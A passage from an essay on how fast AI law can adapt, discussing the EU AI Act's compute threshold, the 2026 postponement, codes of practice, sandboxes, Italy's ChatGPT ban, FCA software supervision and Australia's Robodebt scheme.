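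The number also illustrates the pacing problem. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI software becomes about three times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁵ operations to train when the Act entered into force would take only about 1.1 × 10²⁴ two years later, well below the threshold, with the same abilities. The total also leaves out the computing a finished model uses to answer a question, although models often give better answers when they work on a problem for longer.

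This seems to be a reason to lower the threshold if its purpose is to catch models above a fixed level of danger. But the Act is meant to catch models that match the most advanced ones, and companies keep increasing the size of their largest training runs. If those runs grow fourfold each year, the threshold would have to rise to 1.6 × 10²⁶ after two years to catch only the same leading group. More frequent revision cannot settle which purpose is right, because in Sandberg's terms that is an ethical gap rather than a cybernetic one, such as an outdated number.

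The Commission can also designate a capable model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after a warning from a panel of independent scientists. But someone must first notice that the model is dangerous, which brings back the response delay that an automatic threshold avoids.

### When slow law is useful

If the EU had passed the Act within a year of the proposal, the law would have had no specific rules for general-purpose models when ChatGPT appeared. The slow negotiations let legislators see the new technology first. Sandberg argues for patience more generally because people will probably have better information later and a hasty choice can be impossible to reverse. More time therefore helps with problems that people solve mainly by learning from experience.

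Waiting can also expose people to harm and let businesses come to depend on practices that legislators later want to forbid. The value of waiting depends on how easily legislators could have corrected an early law. The 2026 amendment took eight months, so the EU could perhaps have passed a simpler Act in 2022 and added rules for general-purpose models in 2023. But an early law could also have used the wrong categories, and companies that had adapted to them might have resisted the change.

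Slow lawmaking can also produce more stable rules, because a statute is much harder to undo than an executive order. In October 2023 President Joe Biden ordered companies to tell the US government about AI training runs that used more than 10²⁶ operations. He didn't need a vote in Congress, and his successor, Donald Trump, revoked the order on his first day in office, less than 15 months later.

The EU gave up some of this stability when it postponed the deadline. A company that spent 2025 preparing for August 2026 spent money earlier than it had to, while a rival that did nothing got another 16 months. If businesses expect last-minute postponements, they have less reason to prepare for the next deadline, which makes another postponement more likely.

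Speeding up every change would create a different problem. Sandberg writes of a "change budget", the amount of change that a person, a program or an organisation can absorb without losing its identity. The budget concerns the amount of change, but the same transformation is often easier to accept when it happens gradually. Suppose an authority with 50 inspectors hires ten new ones a year. The experienced inspectors can teach them how to judge a difficult case. If it hires 50 in a month, its staff doubles, but half of them have never handled a difficult case.

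Frequent amendments use up regulators' and companies' limited capacity to adapt. Adapting quickly helps an organisation keep control now but leaves it less able to adapt later. The idea is hard to apply because nobody has worked out how to measure this capacity, so any organisation that dislikes a new rule can claim that it has none left.

### Faster kinds of rules

Sandberg proposes adaptive governance, which he describes as a system that observes events, remembers past ones and adjusts incentives as information arrives. In his view, even the system's values should be open to revision. Governments have tried several tools that do some of these things.

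A code of practice lets experts write detailed rules outside the legislative process. Independent experts began drafting the code for general-purpose models in autumn 2024, with about 1,000 participants, and published it in July 2025. The code was ten weeks late and appeared three weeks before the duties began, but it took only about a quarter as long as the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does. The European Union says such codes have "limited legal effect". Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel, whom Niestadt cites, complains that writing guidelines for the Act takes too long and favours established companies, which can more easily spare staff for the work.

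Delegated powers let the Commission amend details such as the 10²⁵ threshold. Parliament and the governments have three months to object and can extend this to six. If software becomes three times as efficient each year, the number of operations needed for the same result falls from 10²⁵ to about 5.8 × 10²⁴ in six months. The Commission also needs time to prepare changes, and the 2026 amendment gives it just over a year to adopt delegated acts that remove overlaps between the AI Act and product safety laws.

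An expiry date forces legislators to look at a law again. The US Congress set 16 surveillance provisions of the 2001 Patriot Act to expire at the end of 2005. The deadline led to a debate and some new safeguards, but after some short extensions, Congress made 14 of the provisions permanent in 2006. For AI, the danger might instead be that a divided legislature lets a needed protection lapse.

Regulatory sandboxes let companies try new products under supervision before the usual rules fully apply. Britain's financial regulator, the FCA, opened one in 2016. A study by economists at the Bank for International Settlements and elsewhere found that firms in the sandbox raised about 15 per cent more capital after entering than comparable firms outside it. This suggests supervision reassured investors, but it does not show that regulators learned faster or that customers were safer. The 2026 amendment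 allows the Commission's AI Office to open an EU-wide sandbox.

Emergency orders are the fastest tool. On 20 March 2023, a fault in ChatGPT exposed some users' conversation titles and payment details. Ten days later, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, under a privacy law years older than ChatGPT. In response, OpenAI blocked access from Italy. It restored the service on 28 April, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for refusing the use of personal data in training.

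The block also had side effects. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a code-sharing site, fell by about half in the first two working days before recovering, and that people turned to tools to bypass the block. The full investigation lasted until December 2024. An emergency order suits a problem that existing law already covers, but it cannot settle what the law should say about a new problem.

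Regulators can also use existing powers while they wait for new ones. Rathi (2026), in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*, a speech as chief executive of the FCA, said that "Legislation will never keep up". He gave the example of Buy Now Pay Later, a form of short-term credit for shoppers, which took about six years to come under the FCA's supervision. In 2022, before that supervision began, the FCA used general consumer law to get four lenders to change potentially unfair contract terms.

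### Supervision by software

Stock exchanges already halt trading by rule, without waiting for an official. Rathi said that the FCA was exploring a broader use of software, with AI agents as a "first responder" to help it spot market abuse sooner, but he reported no results. The FCA receives about a billion rows of data a day. A person reading one row a second without stopping would need almost 32 years to finish one day's data, so software has to do the first search.

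People would still have to deal with what the software finds. If it flagged one row in a million, the FCA would get 1,000 alerts a day, and at ten minutes each, handling them would take 21 people working full-time. The FCA could raise the threshold for an alert and miss more abuse, or let the software act by itself.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), the philosopher John Danaher objected to giving software that much power. "Algocracy" means rule by algorithm. He argues that government is legitimate only if citizens can understand decisions and take part in making them, however good the results are. An algorithm may decide more accurately than officials and still leave people unable to question it. Danaher doubts that there is an easy solution, because refusing to use such systems means giving up their benefits, and keeping a person involved helps only if that person can follow the system's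 reasoning.

One reply is that human officials can be opaque too, and that software at least applies the same rule to everyone. This is a good argument when the rule is simple and public, such as a vehicle weight limit, but it is weaker when the rule is wrong, because software then repeats the mistake much faster than officials could.

From 2016, Australia's automated welfare checks, known as Robodebt, compared welfare payments with tax records and spread each person's yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and was unemployed in the second appeared to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including those when they had correctly claimed benefits. The software then calculated a debt, and the person had to prove it was wrong.

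The number of checks rose from about 20,000 a year to as many as 20,000 a week, while appeals and court cases continued at their old pace. The government conceded in court in November 2019 that averaged income alone was not a lawful basis for a debt. In May 2020 it promised to repay A$721 million for some 470,000 debts, almost four years after it had begun issuing them in large numbers.
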